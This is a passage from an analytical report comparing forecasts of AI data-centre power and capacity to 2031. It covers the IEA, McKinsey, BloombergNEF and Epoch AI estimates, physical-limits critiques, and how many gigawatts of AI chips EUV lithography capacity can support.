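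Bain also doubted that anyone could pay for this build-out. It estimated that the work would cost $500 billion a year and require $2 trillion of annual revenue, $800 billion more than companies could find by moving their own computing to the cloud and reinvesting savings from AI. The large cloud companies are investing before that revenue arrives, and will spend more than $500 billion in 2026.

JLL, a property services company, also expects about 200 GW by 2030. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, forecasts 194 GW in the United States alone in 2035, according to James (2026), *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*. That is almost as much as Bain and JLL expect for the whole world by 2030.

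| Forecaster | Figure | Area and year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euronews, on the IEA | about 1,000 TWh | World, 2030 | Electricity used in a year by all data centres |
| McKinsey | about 220 GW | World, 2030 | Capacity demand for all data centres |
| McKinsey | 156 GW | World, 2030 | The AI part of that demand |
| JLL | 200 GW | World, 2030 | Capacity of all data centres |
| Bain | 200 GW | World, 2030 | Computing requirements, with no separate figure for AI |
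| James, on BloombergNEF | 194 GW | United States, 2035 | Power demand of all data centres |

### A survey of experts

*Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, a study of AI's effect on the climate, includes a higher estimate. The researchers consulted 17 people from universities, charities, technology companies and international bodies. They interviewed 15 about how and how soon AI might affect efforts to limit climate change, and about the best and worst outcomes for 2050. Twelve took part in the workshops and surveys that produced numbers for the study's energy model.

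One question was how much electricity AI would use, as a share of the world's 2024 electricity use. The median answer for 2030 was 4.5% (1,395 TWh), the 20th percentile was 1.7% (530 TWh) and the 80th was 7.5% (2,309 TWh). The IEA's figure of 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres is below the 20th percentile.

The median equals an average draw of 159 GW, including cooling. The researchers divided this by a PUE of 1.1, 1.3 or 1.6 to get 145, 122 or 99 GW of IT power. A PUE of 1.6 is unlikely for new AI sites, so the higher IT power figures are more realistic. These figures are averages over a year, so the installed capacity would have to be larger.

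Twelve people are a small sample, and the organisers chose them for a climate study, so they may know less about chip factories than the industry's own analysts. Their median answer therefore deserves little weight as a forecast, but the wide spread of answers is good evidence of how uncertain specialists are.

### The forecasts on one basis

Europe 2031's figures cover only AI and count the power used by the whole facility. Comparing the other forecasts with them requires removing conventional computing, converting electricity use to capacity, and multiplying IT power by up to 1.4 to get facility power.

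One way to estimate AI capacity from the IEA's forecast is to start with electricity use. The IEA projects that AI-focused data centres will use 465 TWh in 2030, an average of 53 GW. At a load factor of 50% to 70%, their capacity would be 76 to 106 GW.

The second starts from servers and needs no load factor. By Epoch AI's count, the servers holding all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 18 GW, including about 10 GW added that year. If yearly additions rise evenly to the IEA's 20 GW in 2030, they total 80 GW over five years. If they reach 20 GW in 2026 and stay there, they total 100 GW. Including networking, cooling and losses multiplies the power by 1.6, for a total of about 160 to 190 GW, without subtracting retired chips.

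The IEA's spending forecast supports the second method. Spencer and Singh expect $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres from 2026 to 2030, and put the cost of an advanced AI site at $40 to $50 billion per gigawatt. At that cost, the investment would buy 78 to 98 GW, about as much as the new servers need, though some of the money will go to conventional data centres.

| Forecast for 2030 | Published figure | AI capacity at full facility power |
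|---|---|---|
| Europe 2031's path | 300 GW | 300 GW |
| Spencer and Singh, from electricity | 465 TWh | 76–106 GW |
| Spencer and Singh, from servers | about 20 GW added a year | 160–190 GW |
| McKinsey, central scenario | 156 GW | 156 GW, or 218 GW if the figure is IT power |
| Bain and JLL | 200 GW | 100–140 GW, or up to 196 GW if the figure is IT power |
| *Artificial intelligence drives divergent emission futures*, median | 1,395 TWh | 227–318 GW |

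The range for Bain and JLL assumes that AI makes up 50% to 70% of all capacity, with the low end as in the IEA's electricity figures and the high end as in McKinsey's.

The two results for the IEA are far apart because its electricity figure is low for the number of servers it expects. An average of 53 GW is about 30% of what 160 to 190 GW of equipment could draw. Retired chips and slow installation would explain some of this, and light use could explain most of the rest. If the smaller fleet, 98 GW of servers, drew 46% of its rated power, as in the Berkeley laboratory's central case, it would use about 515 TWh a year with networking and cooling. At 70%, it would use nearly 800 TWh. So the IEA's chip forecast could be right and its electricity forecast much too low if companies keep their servers busy.

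The server count is a better basis for comparison because the chip-supply projections also count hardware regardless of its use. Europe 2031's path of 300 GW is almost six times the IEA's average of 53 GW for AI. Different definitions account for a factor of 3 to 3.6, and real disagreement accounts for the remaining factor of 1.6 to 1.9. McKinsey's central scenario leaves a similar gap, a factor of 1.4 to 1.9. Bain and JLL may be further away, at 1.5 to 3. The experts' median, once converted, is about as high as the chip-supply path.

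The disagreement is clearest in yearly additions. Going from 66 GW at the end of 2026 to 300 GW four years later would require adding about 58 GW a year, which means 37 GW of new servers. The IEA expects about 20 GW of new servers in 2030. If capacity is growing as fast in 2026 as Europe 2031 assumes, the world is already adding about 23 GW of servers this year. The IEA's Base Case would then require annual production of AI servers, measured in gigawatts, to stop growing almost at once and stay flat until the end of the decade.

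The memory shortage makes a pause plausible in 2027, when supply allows about 25 GW. But Spencer and Singh also note that memory makers are racing to build new chip factories, which take about two years to bring into operation, so the shortage is a weaker reason to expect low output in 2029 and 2030.

### Whether efficiency could hold demand down

Better chips and software could also keep electricity use low. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding an AI sector to the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), a model of how the economy, energy supply, land use and emissions affect one another. GCAM finds the prices at which supply and demand balance in each market. In the new version, the AI sector competes for electricity with homes, factories and other users.

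The researchers measured AI's output by the number of calculations it performs. Its electricity use is:

E(t) = S(t) × γ(t)

Here S is the number of calculations in year t, and γ is the energy each calculation needs, including cooling and networking. The model derives S from economic growth and prices, and the researchers set γ.

In Kim and colleagues' baseline, γ never improves, and American AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050, roughly a tenth of the country's electricity. They calibrated the baseline to existing estimates and doubled the energy per calculation to match observed electricity use, so the 2030 figure is not an independent forecast. It is also nearly as much as the IEA expects AI to use worldwide.

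They then assume that efficiency improves. In a "Rapid" scenario, computing performance per unit of energy doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, a gain of about 34% a year. Electricity demand falls so far that the researchers call the result implausible and use it only as a stress test. In a "Slow" scenario, efficiency improves by about 180% per decade, and demand falls below the baseline by less.

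The other experiments changed how strongly demand for AI responds to prices and incomes. Changing the price response over a wide range moved electricity use by no more than 5% in either direction, which Kim and colleagues attribute to AI data centres having high fixed costs and running continuously. Changing the income response had a much larger effect. In the baseline, a 1% rise in income increases demand for AI by 2.5%. Raising that to 3.5% increased mid-century electricity use by about 150%. However, the studies of comparable services that the researchers cite suggest that demand rises by only 1.6% to 2% for each 1% rise in income.

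In this model, then, higher electricity prices would do little to slow AI, and the outcome depends on whether efficiency keeps improving faster than demand grows. This result is useful for thinking about 2050, but the model has a serious weakness as a guide to 2030 because it makes demand for AI grow too slowly. With γ fixed, electricity use and calculations rise together, so AI computing doubles between 2030 and 2050 in the baseline, whereas the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 alone.

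Recent experience also suggests that efficiency gains will not hold down electricity demand before 2030. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025 because people used AI more and for more energy-intensive tasks. Generating video or running an AI agent on a long task can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

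### Why the forecasts keep rising

The main objection to these forecasts is that forecasters keep having to raise them. In April 2025 BloombergNEF expected American data centres to need about 78 GW in 2035. In December it raised this by 36% to 106 GW, and in July 2026 by another 83% to 194 GW. As James points out, the projection grew about 2.5 times in 15 months. When large revisions all go in the same direction, the method probably incorporates new information too slowly, and the latest figure may be too low as well.

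The IEA's forecast for total data-centre electricity use in 2030 has been much steadier, rising from 945 to about 1,000 TWh in 19 months. Its 2025 report projected that accelerated servers' electricity use would grow by 30% a year, but use in AI-focused data centres, a slightly different category, grew by 50% in the first year. The IEA's forecast of 465 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2030 now requires growth to slow to about 25% a year. If growth stayed at 50%, they would use more than 1,100 TWh by then, which is more than the IEA expects for all data centres.

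Other figures suggest that the IEA's forecasts are too low. Its 2025 report implies that American data centres will use about 425 TWh in 2030, while the Berkeley laboratory's 2026 study projects 649 TWh. The IEA also expects $3.9 trillion of investment over five years, an average of $780 billion a year. That is barely more than the $715 billion that the leading cloud companies alone plan to spend in 2026, according to Spencer and Singh.

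Forecasters reply that much of the apparent boom consists of projects nobody will build. Spencer and Singh give the example of Texas, where large users of power, about three quarters of them data centres, had asked the grid operator for 63 GW of connections by December 2024. By January 2026 the requests had passed 230 GW, in a state whose record demand is 85 GW. A forecast based on those requests would have grown more than 3.5-fold in 13 months. The data centres that do get built also fill up gradually.

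Even serious projects can fail. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth $98 billion, and developers in China have cancelled many others. Investors have also become more cautious, and the stock market value of the large cloud companies stopped rising after October 2025. If lenders lost confidence, construction would slow even if chips and power were available.

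Forecasters also work with poor data. Spencer told the Eindhoven conference that recent studies disagree by orders of magnitude even about how much electricity data centres used in past years. The IEA had to infer the electricity use of Amazon, one of the largest operators, from the company's water figures. This gives forecasters reason to leave out a project until they see construction, and to raise their estimates as evidence arrives. Spencer called the IEA's projections "necessarily short-term".

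This is a good defence against critics who point to connection queues or announcements, but a much weaker one against the chip-supply projections, which start from hardware that customers have already bought. To defend the Base Case against those projections, the IEA has to show that shortages of memory, power equipment or money will hold server output near its 2026 level for four more years.

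## The objection that the projections leave out physical limits

Forecasters at least argue among themselves about shortages of memory, power equipment and money. A broader criticism comes mostly from people outside AI forecasting. In their view, AI scenarios treat energy and materials as always available to anyone who can pay, and so count on a build-out that the physical world cannot supply. The argument has four steps:

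1. AI compute can grow only if its physical inputs, such as chips, power plants, copper and water, grow roughly in proportion.
2. Some of these inputs cannot grow as fast as the projections require.
3. The projections do not model these inputs.
4. Their totals, and the conclusions people draw from them, are therefore too high.

The first two steps would be enough on their own, because if the supply of an essential input cannot grow fast enough, 373 GW is too high whether or not anyone modelled that input. The third step explains how forecasters could have missed the problem, but it proves little by itself, because an input that nobody models may be plentiful.

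### Who makes the objection

The oldest version of this objection comes from ecological economics, which studies the economy as a physical process inside the natural world. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, one of the field's founders, argued in the 1970s that all production turns concentrated energy and materials into waste. Standard models of economic growth explain output by capital and labour, and often have no term for energy or minerals. Ecological economists consider that omission a mistake, and would find the same mistake in a scenario where compute grows tenfold because investors want it to.

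*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) applies this reasoning to computing. Processing information takes energy, so information technology cannot free an economy from the limits to growth. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* makes a long-run argument about what happens to any finite resource when its use keeps growing. The standard formula is:

years until exhaustion = ln(1 + g × R / E) ÷ g

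Here R is the size of the resource, E is the first year's use and g is the growth rate. Because R appears only inside the logarithm, even a much larger resource would last only a little longer. The paper considers growth in electricity use rising from 3% to 15% a year, which would cut the doubling time from 23 years to five.

Projected growth to 2031 falls far short of this kind of limit. The world used about 31,000 TWh of electricity in 2024. Even at full load, 373 GW of AI compute would use about a tenth of that. Reaching that capacity would add about 1.6% of the 2024 total each year, much less than the extra 12 percentage points in the paper's example. If a physical constraint holds AI back by 2031, it will be how fast suppliers can expand, not the size of the world's energy resources.

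O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that developing advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy will probably increase social, environmental and existential risks, and they recommend post-growth policies. Their argument gives reasons for wanting less AI compute, but the world could still build 373 GW even if they are entirely right.

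*The Global Energy and Emissions Footprint of AI Diffusion* objects that most studies count the electricity data centres use but leave out the energy that goes into making chips, steel and cement. Moving a single EUV lithography machine to Taiwan, for example, takes three cargo planes, 40 freight containers and 20 trucks. When it includes these supply chains, the paper attributes up to 1.1% of the world's energy demand in 2026 to AI, compared with 0.2% in an estimate based on electricity alone. Part of the difference comes from the paper's very broad definition of AI, which includes industrial robots and any software that uses neural networks or symbolic logic. A larger footprint does not in itself limit how much compute can be built, but it does mean that AI depends on more suppliers, any of which could fall behind.

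Other critics object to particular scenarios. Nautilus' *A reality check on superhuman AI* considers a 100-gigawatt computing cluster and argues that nobody can increase production of an advanced product without also increasing production of all its components. Plans also need approval and people to carry them out, which takes time. CERN, the European physics laboratory, spent $20 million and several years just planning its next collider. *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay in the newsletter The Seneca Effect, accuses a book by the entrepreneur Emad Mostaque of dismissing any scarcity of energy, copper, lithium or cooling water. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* similarly says that AI 2027 ignores the practical constraints of chip manufacturing, data-centre construction and energy distribution.

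Frederike Kaltheuner's *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast* focuses on Europe 2031's recommendations. In Europe 2031's more ambitious scenario, Europe has 15% of the world's AI compute by 2031, or about 55 GW, up from about 2 GW today. Kaltheuner calculates that this would use about 480 TWh a year, more than all of Germany used in 2024, on a continent that already has expensive power and a lagging grid. The calculation assumes full load. At a load factor of 50% to 70%, it would be 240 to 340 TWh, still at least half of Germany's consumption. In *From Chips to Grids*, the European think tank interface also expects energy to become a central constraint on large AI sites in Europe. These are serious objections to building in Europe, but they don't affect the world total, since companies could install the same chips elsewhere.

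### Growth rates and shares

If capacity is measured in gigawatts, the first step of the argument is true of electricity by definition, because a gigawatt of AI compute needs a gigawatt of power. But the amount of computing can grow faster than the power it uses. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the American Electric Power Research Institute wrote with Epoch AI, reports that the computing used to train the largest models has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, while the power required has grown by a factor of 2.2. Better chips and longer training runs account for the difference. A fixed supply of power would therefore slow the growth of computing without stopping it.

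Comparing growth rates is not enough to establish the second step. AI uses only a small share of many inputs, so even if their supply grows by only a few per cent a year, AI can grow much faster for years by taking supply from other buyers. That is why Dean could project rapid growth until 2027 even though TSMC's most advanced production lines were expanding by only about 15% a year.

An input whose supply grows slowly limits AI only once AI needs a large share of it, or where other users will not or cannot use less. Chipmakers can sell to the highest bidder, but a utility has less freedom because it has to keep supplying the homes and factories already on its grid. The objection is therefore strongest for inputs where AI already dominates demand, such as high-bandwidth memory, and for inputs where buyers cannot easily get supply sooner by paying more.

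### What each study models

Some forecasters have studied physical limits directly. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) estimated how large a training run each of four constraints would allow: electric power, chip manufacturing, training data and the delays in passing data around very large computers. Epoch AI later summarised the conclusion, saying that compute for the largest single training run could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030, when the run would require more than 5 GW of power. These figures do not cover the world's total capacity.

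Epoch AI's 2025 study with EPRI asked how much power the largest training runs would need if trends continued. The calculation divides the growth in computing by the improvement in energy efficiency and by the growth in the length of training runs:

growth in power = 4.2 ÷ (1.33 to 1.52) ÷ (1.1 to 1.2) ≈ 2.3 to 2.9 times a year

The range is 2.2 to 2.9 when it includes uncertainty about the growth in computing. The largest training run would then need 4–16 GW in 2030, up from 100–150 MW in 2025. The researchers also find it plausible that AI worldwide will have more than 100 GW by 2030. But they acknowledge that their forecast leaves out supply constraints, and say it is unclear whether a 10 GW training run will be feasible by then, even if developers spread it over several sites.

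CSIS tested whether money, chips or power could constrain the American build-out. In its most aggressive case, the yearly cost of interest and depreciation on AI data centres rises from about $30 billion in 2024 to $430 billion in 2030. CSIS considers this manageable because American businesses as a whole spent $5.2 trillion on interest and depreciation in 2023. It estimates that American data centres would need chips equivalent to 159 million H100s in 2030, or 15% to 50% of what TSMC could make that year. CSIS considers that feasible too, though in the worst case most of TSMC's other customers would have to turn to less advanced manufacturers. A war over Taiwan would invalidate that conclusion.

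Power is the hardest of the three. In the projection, AI's demand in the United States rises from 4 GW to 84 GW. The country's total peak demand was 745 GW in 2024. CSIS describes long queues for grid connections, slow permits, and multi-year waits for transformers and gas turbines, but does not calculate how much they would reduce the total. The 84 GW is therefore what AI would need if investment continued as projected, and the study does not establish whether the United States could supply it.

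The tables below show how each study treats twelve inputs in calculating its total. "Limit" means the study estimates or judges how far supply holds down the total. "Enough" means it compares supply with AI's needs and finds supply sufficient. "Need only" means it calculates what AI would require but not whether suppliers could deliver it. "Indirect" means the input affects the total only through a past trend or someone else's forecast. A dash means the input has no separate part in the calculation, even if the study mentions it as a risk.

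| Study | Wafers | Memory | Packaging | Lithography | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (Dean) | enough until 2027 | limit | limit | – | need only |
| Europe 2031 | – | rough limit | rough limit | limit | – |
| RAND | indirect | indirect | indirect | indirect | – |
| IEA | indirect | limit | indirect | indirect | limit |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | enough | limit | limit | – | need only |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | indirect | indirect | indirect | indirect | indirect |
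| CSIS | enough | – | – | – | enough |

| Study | Generation | Grid equipment | Metals and gases | Fuel | Water | Labour | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (Dean) | need only | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Europe 2031 | need only | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| RAND | need only | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| IEA | enough | limit | need only | enough | need only | – | limit, in low case |
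| Epoch AI, 2024 | limit | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Epoch AI and EPRI, 2025 | need only | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| CSIS | need only | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The critics' third step is mostly right about everything except chips. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* is right that the projections leave out construction and energy distribution, but wrong that they leave out semiconductor manufacturing, which is the basis of Dean's whole calculation. The three studies behind the highest totals all calculate how much electricity AI would need without calculating how much it could get. None of the totals accounts for labour.

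The IEA models the most inputs and has the lowest forecast, but this is only weak support for the critics. The IEA's total depends mainly on how many servers it expects manufacturers to ship, and most of the inputs in the second table do little to lower it.

Another study, by Wijnhoven and Paccou, builds physical limits into its four scenarios, which have names such as "limits to growth" and "energy crunch". According to Fan, Wilson and colleagues in *Data centre energy demand projections within shared socioeconomic pathways*, these scenarios have AI's electricity use rising from 100 TWh in 2025 to between 510 and 880 TWh in 2030, then reaching between 190 and 1,370 TWh in 2035. Electricity use grows at least fivefold by 2030 in all four scenarios, but falls after that in at least one. On this view, a forecast for 2031 could be roughly right and still be a poor guide to the decade that follows.

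### Leaving an input out or judging it sufficient

A blank in the table can mean that a forecaster forgot an input, or that the input, like sand, was too plentiful to be worth modelling. An entry of "enough" is a claim that others can check. Dean gives figures for the share of wafers that AI chips used in 2023, how fast that share could rise, and roughly when it would start to slow production. If AI chips turn out to need twice as much of TSMC's capacity, the forecast is wrong and readers can trace the error to those figures. Dean gives no figures for water or transformers, so readers cannot tell whether Dean considered them.

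"Need only" is the entry most likely to mislead, because a calculation of what AI needs can be mistaken for a test of whether it can be supplied. Dean, for example, compares AI's needs with total American generating capacity, most of which already has customers. Dean expects that capacity to grow by 70 GW, from 1,280 to 1,350 GW, by the end of 2027. AI in the United States would by then need roughly 40 GW more than in 2024, which is more than half of the growth. The 70 GW is also maximum output, and it includes solar and wind farms, which produce much less on average. National shares also hide local problems. Fan and colleagues point out that data centres add little to the world's electricity demand but are concentrated in a few places.

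Europe 2031 does allow for memory and packaging, but only roughly. It calculates how much AI compute the world's EUV machines could in theory produce, then halves the result to account for other bottlenecks and for chips that are not for AI. It gives no evidence for choosing 50% over 30% or 70%.

One critique of AI 2027 overstates the computers and power of OpenBrain, the scenario's fictional leading company, several times over, as commenters pointed out. In the scenario, OpenBrain has 15 to 20 million H100e in 2027 and uses about 10 GW, or 0.8% of American generating capacity. The critique assigns it 100 million H100e, which is Dean's figure for the whole world, and 70 GW, or about 5% of American capacity.

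The mistake matters because the world might still reach 70 GW through ten firms in several countries, even if no single firm could. The mistake also drew attention away from a weakness in the forecast, its low figure for power per chip. On Epoch AI's basis, the leading company would need about 18 GW instead of 10, which would have been a better argument for the critic's conclusion.

### The reply that only the scarcest input matters

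Forecasters can defend the gaps in the tables by pointing out that a missing input matters only if it is scarcer than the ones they modelled. If every gigawatt needs a fixed amount of each input, then:

total capacity = the smallest of (supply of an input ÷ amount needed per gigawatt)

If there were enough chips for 300 GW, enough electricity for 400 GW and enough copper for 2,000 GW, the total would be 300 GW, and modeling copper in detail would not change it. This is a good reason to leave out most inputs, as long as the forecaster has found the scarcest one. But if the grid could supply only 200 GW, a forecast based on chips alone would be 50% too high, even with a perfect model of chip production.

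The formula can also be too pessimistic, because companies can often replace a scarce input with a more available one. Developers who cannot get a grid connection can install gas turbines on site, and they can split a large training run across several sites if one cannot get enough power. Google has already trained models across data centres in different metropolitan areas, according to EPRI, although long distances reduce efficiency and require extensive new fibre-optic links. So a shortage at one site, or of one way of supplying power, does not set a limit for the world.

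The reply fails when several inputs come from the same suppliers. Data centres need transformers, and so do the power plants that supply them. Suppose factories can make 100 transformers a year, and the planned data centres and new power plants need 60 each. A forecaster who checks each separately will find enough transformers, but together they need 120. Chip factories, electric cars and other new industry add to the demand. CSIS expects sources other than generative AI to add more than 50 GW to American peak demand by 2035.

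A single shock can also hit several parts of the supply chain at once if they share an input. TSMC uses about a tenth of Taiwan's electricity, most of which comes from coal and natural gas. A disruption to world fuel supplies could reduce chip production in Taiwan and raise the cost of running data centres in Europe at the same time. A model that treats chips and electricity as separate limits would leave out this shared risk.

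The reply also fails when the scarcest input changes over time. In Dean's forecast, packaging and memory limit production until 2027, and wafers limit it after that. Each shortage gives suppliers a reason to expand, but expansion takes years, and suppliers of other inputs may not expand until their own products run short. If a memory shortage limits the number of servers in 2027, utilities may see little reason to order extra turbines. When new memory factories open in 2029, the turbines could still be several years away. Growth would then be slower than a model of either memory or electricity alone would predict. But if utilities and developers keep building during the memory shortage, they will have spare power and buildings ready when the chips arrive.

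Finally, small doubts about many inputs add up. If a forecaster is 95% confident that each of the twelve inputs in the tables will be sufficient, and the risks are independent, the chance that all twelve will be sufficient is only 54%. The real figure would be higher because the risks are partly linked. For example, a boom that pays for new memory factories will also pay for new transformers. Even so, a forecaster who rightly expects enough of each input could be wrong to expect enough of all twelve.

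## How many gigawatts of AI chips can be made each year

The highest projections model chips more carefully than any other input, yet estimates of how many the world can make differ widely. Europe 2031's path requires about 73 GW of new AI capacity in 2031, while Enverus, an energy analytics company, expects factories to make only 25 GW of AI chips a year by 2030. Most of that gap probably comes from measuring power differently. The rest depends on how much of the world's chipmaking equipment AI companies can take over from the makers of phones, computers and other products.

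### The production chain and how fast it can grow

A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer through a stencil called a mask. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the machine produces by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Dylan Patel said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that a wafer of the 3-nanometre (3 nm) generation, which the newest AI chips use, goes through about 70 rounds of patterning, about 20 of them with EUV.

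Memory makers use the same machines for the finest layers of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers. They stack DRAM chips to make HBM. TSMC then mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on a common base, a form of advanced packaging it calls CoWoS. Epoch AI assumes that packaging begins only about eight weeks before a finished chip ships, but adding capacity takes much longer.

| Stage | Time needed to expand | Recent growth |
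|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Years for parts suppliers to expand, then months to install each machine | About 65 deliveries in 2026, with 85 planned for 2027 |
| Processor wafers | Two to three years for a new factory | World output of 3 and 5 nm wafers rose by about half in 2025 |
| Memory | About two years for a new factory | HBM sales doubled in value in 2025 |
| Packaging | Less than a chip factory | TSMC's capacity nearly doubled in 2025 |

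ASML is slow to expand because few companies can make the parts. The light source comes from San Diego, and the stage that moves the mask comes from Connecticut. The mirrors come mainly from the optics company Zeiss, where Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people work on them. ASML assembles and tests each machine in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and rebuilds it there.

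### The lithography ceiling

Patel's estimate starts from one gigawatt of data-centre capacity filled with Nvidia's Rubin chips. It takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm chips, 6,000 of 5 nm chips and 170,000 of DRAM. At 20 EUV passes each, the 3 nm wafers need 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

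passes per machine per year = 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt of yearly output = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this up to 3.5. He counted 250 to 300 machines already in factories and expected ASML to add 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of about 700. If all of them made AI chips, they could make enough for 200 GW a year. The 3.5 machines needed for each gigawatt cost about $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the data centre, so their price is no obstacle to AI companies.

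Europe 2031 also uses a figure of 700 machines, but for 2031. The growing fleet could make a total of 780 to 870 GW from 2026 onwards. Halving that to allow for other products and other bottlenecks leaves 390 to 430 GW, somewhat more than the 343 GW of additions the projected path needs.

With Dean's four-year chip lifetime, replacements would raise the total to about 440 GW and use up that room. But owners may keep chips longer while supply is tight. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reported that hourly rental prices were still rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which are almost two generations old.

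ASML has since raised its plans above what Patel expected. In July, ASML (2026) planned to expand capacity for its standard EUV machines by 30% in 2027, from about 65 in 2026, and was investigating another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to analysts on the call transcribed in Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and ASML can build them in its existing halls. By October, chief executive Christophe Fouquet was saying that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand and that ASML was looking for ways to exceed the second 30% increase, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026).

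ASML could therefore pass 100 machines a year in 2028, about two years earlier than Patel assumed. The table below starts with 275 machines, adds ASML's planned deliveries through 2028, and then assumes 110 a year. It compares the result with the additions on the logistic curve that leads to 373 GW.

| Year | EUV machines at start of year | AI capacity added | Machines needed | Share of all machines |
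|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 275 | 23 GW | 81 | 29% |
| 2027 | 340 | 38 GW | 132 | 39% |
| 2028 | 425 | 56 GW | 196 | 46% |
| 2029 | 535 | 73 GW | 255 | 48% |
| 2030 | 645 | 80 GW | 280 | 43% |
| 2031 | 755 | 73 GW | 256 | 34% |

AI chips would be hardest to produce in 2028 and 2029, when they would need almost half of all EUV capacity. By 2031 there would be many more EUV machines, and annual additions of AI compute would have stopped growing, so the 73 GW added that year would be easier to produce than the same amount in 2029.

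### Why Enverus expects only 25 gigawatts

*The Binding Constraint* (Haubert, 2026) summarises Enverus's forecast that AI chip production will rise from about 1.2 GW in 2023 to 25 GW in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. In the forecast, AI's share of the world's EUV passes rises from 20% to 25% in 2025 to about 30% by 2030.

Taking 30% of Patel's 200 GW gives 60 GW, which is still 2.4 times Enverus's figure. That is almost exactly the ratio of facility power to chip power:

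200 GW × 30% ÷ 2.44 ≈ 25 GW

Haubert does not specify whether the 25 GW is chip power or facility power, but the figure for 2023 suggests chip power. The AI chips sold by the end of 2024 had a combined chip power of about 5 GW. If that stock had been growing by a factor of 3.4 a year, the historical rate that Europe 2031 gives, the chips added in 2023 came to about 1.1 GW of chip power, or 2.7 GW of facility power. Enverus's figure of 1.2 GW for that year is close to the chip power estimate and far below the facility power estimate.

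The forecast would also be hard to believe if the 25 GW were facility power. The world is already adding at least 23 GW of facility power in 2026, so production would hardly grow for four years while the number of EUV machines more than doubled.

Patel and Enverus also agree about the recent past. The chips sold in 2025 need about 16 GW of facility power. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, making them would have occupied 56 machines, or 19% to 22% of the fleet Patel counted. Enverus estimated 20% to 25%, so the two probably make similar assumptions about output per machine.

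It is unclear whether Patel's "data center capacity" means IT power or facility power. If it means IT power, 30% of his ceiling converts to 34 GW of chip power, near the top of Enverus's range. His full ceiling would be 280 GW of facility power instead of 200 GW, and every share in the table above would fall by almost a third.

Converted to facility power, Enverus's central forecast for 2030 is about 61 GW, with a range of 44 to 85 GW. Europe 2031's path needs about 80 GW that year, near the top of that range. The remaining gap between that path and the central forecast, a factor of 1.3, comes from AI's share of the machines.

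### Whether AI can take a larger share

Enverus expects the share to rise so little because makers of phones, cars and consumer electronics have already claimed the existing EUV capacity, Kearl explains in *Scarcity of the EUV Lithography Machine, Infinite Demand*. AI output therefore grows mainly when new machines arrive. Enverus forecasts that AI will get about a third of the machines ASML adds by 2030, while Europe 2031's path would require around 60%.

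Processor wafers leave the most room for AI chip production to grow. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used only about 10% of TSMC's 3 and 5 nm wafer output in 2025, up from 7% in 2024. Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than the four combined.

That is changing quickly. AI-related chips account for just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will reach 86% in 2027, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. These figures aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, because they cover only 3 nm wafers, while Epoch AI's also include the larger 5 nm output and count only the AI processors themselves. But much of the jump is real, because Nvidia, Google and Amazon are moving their AI chips to 3 nm as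 Apple moves to 2 nm.

Kearl's argument therefore looks too strong. Existing capacity does move between products when one group of buyers will pay more. SemiAnalysis calculates that moving a quarter of 3 nm smartphone production to AI would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips. Patel expects smartphone sales to fall from 1.4 billion a year to between 500 and 600 million in 2027, mainly because memory has become so expensive. That fall in sales would free more wafers.

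Once AI chips use 86% of the 3 nm lines, their production can grow only through new lines or by moving into other process generations. According to Patel, TSMC also prefers to give wafers to makers of ordinary processors because their demand is steadier. When Google asked for more AI chips at the end of 2025, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% more for 2026.

By Patel's figures, the 80 GW needed in 2030 would take about 4.9 million processor wafers. The world's total output of 3 and 5 nm wafers was 3.8 million in 2025, up from 2.5 million in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimates. If output grew each year at half of 2025's rate, it would reach about 12 million in 2030, and AI would need about 40% of that.

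The true requirement may be lower than Patel's figure of 61,000 wafers per gigawatt. The four designers' 10% share comes to about 380,000 wafers for chips that need 16 GW, or roughly 24,000 wafers per gigawatt. Part of the difference may be that Epoch AI leaves out the ordinary processors and networking chips that surround AI chips.

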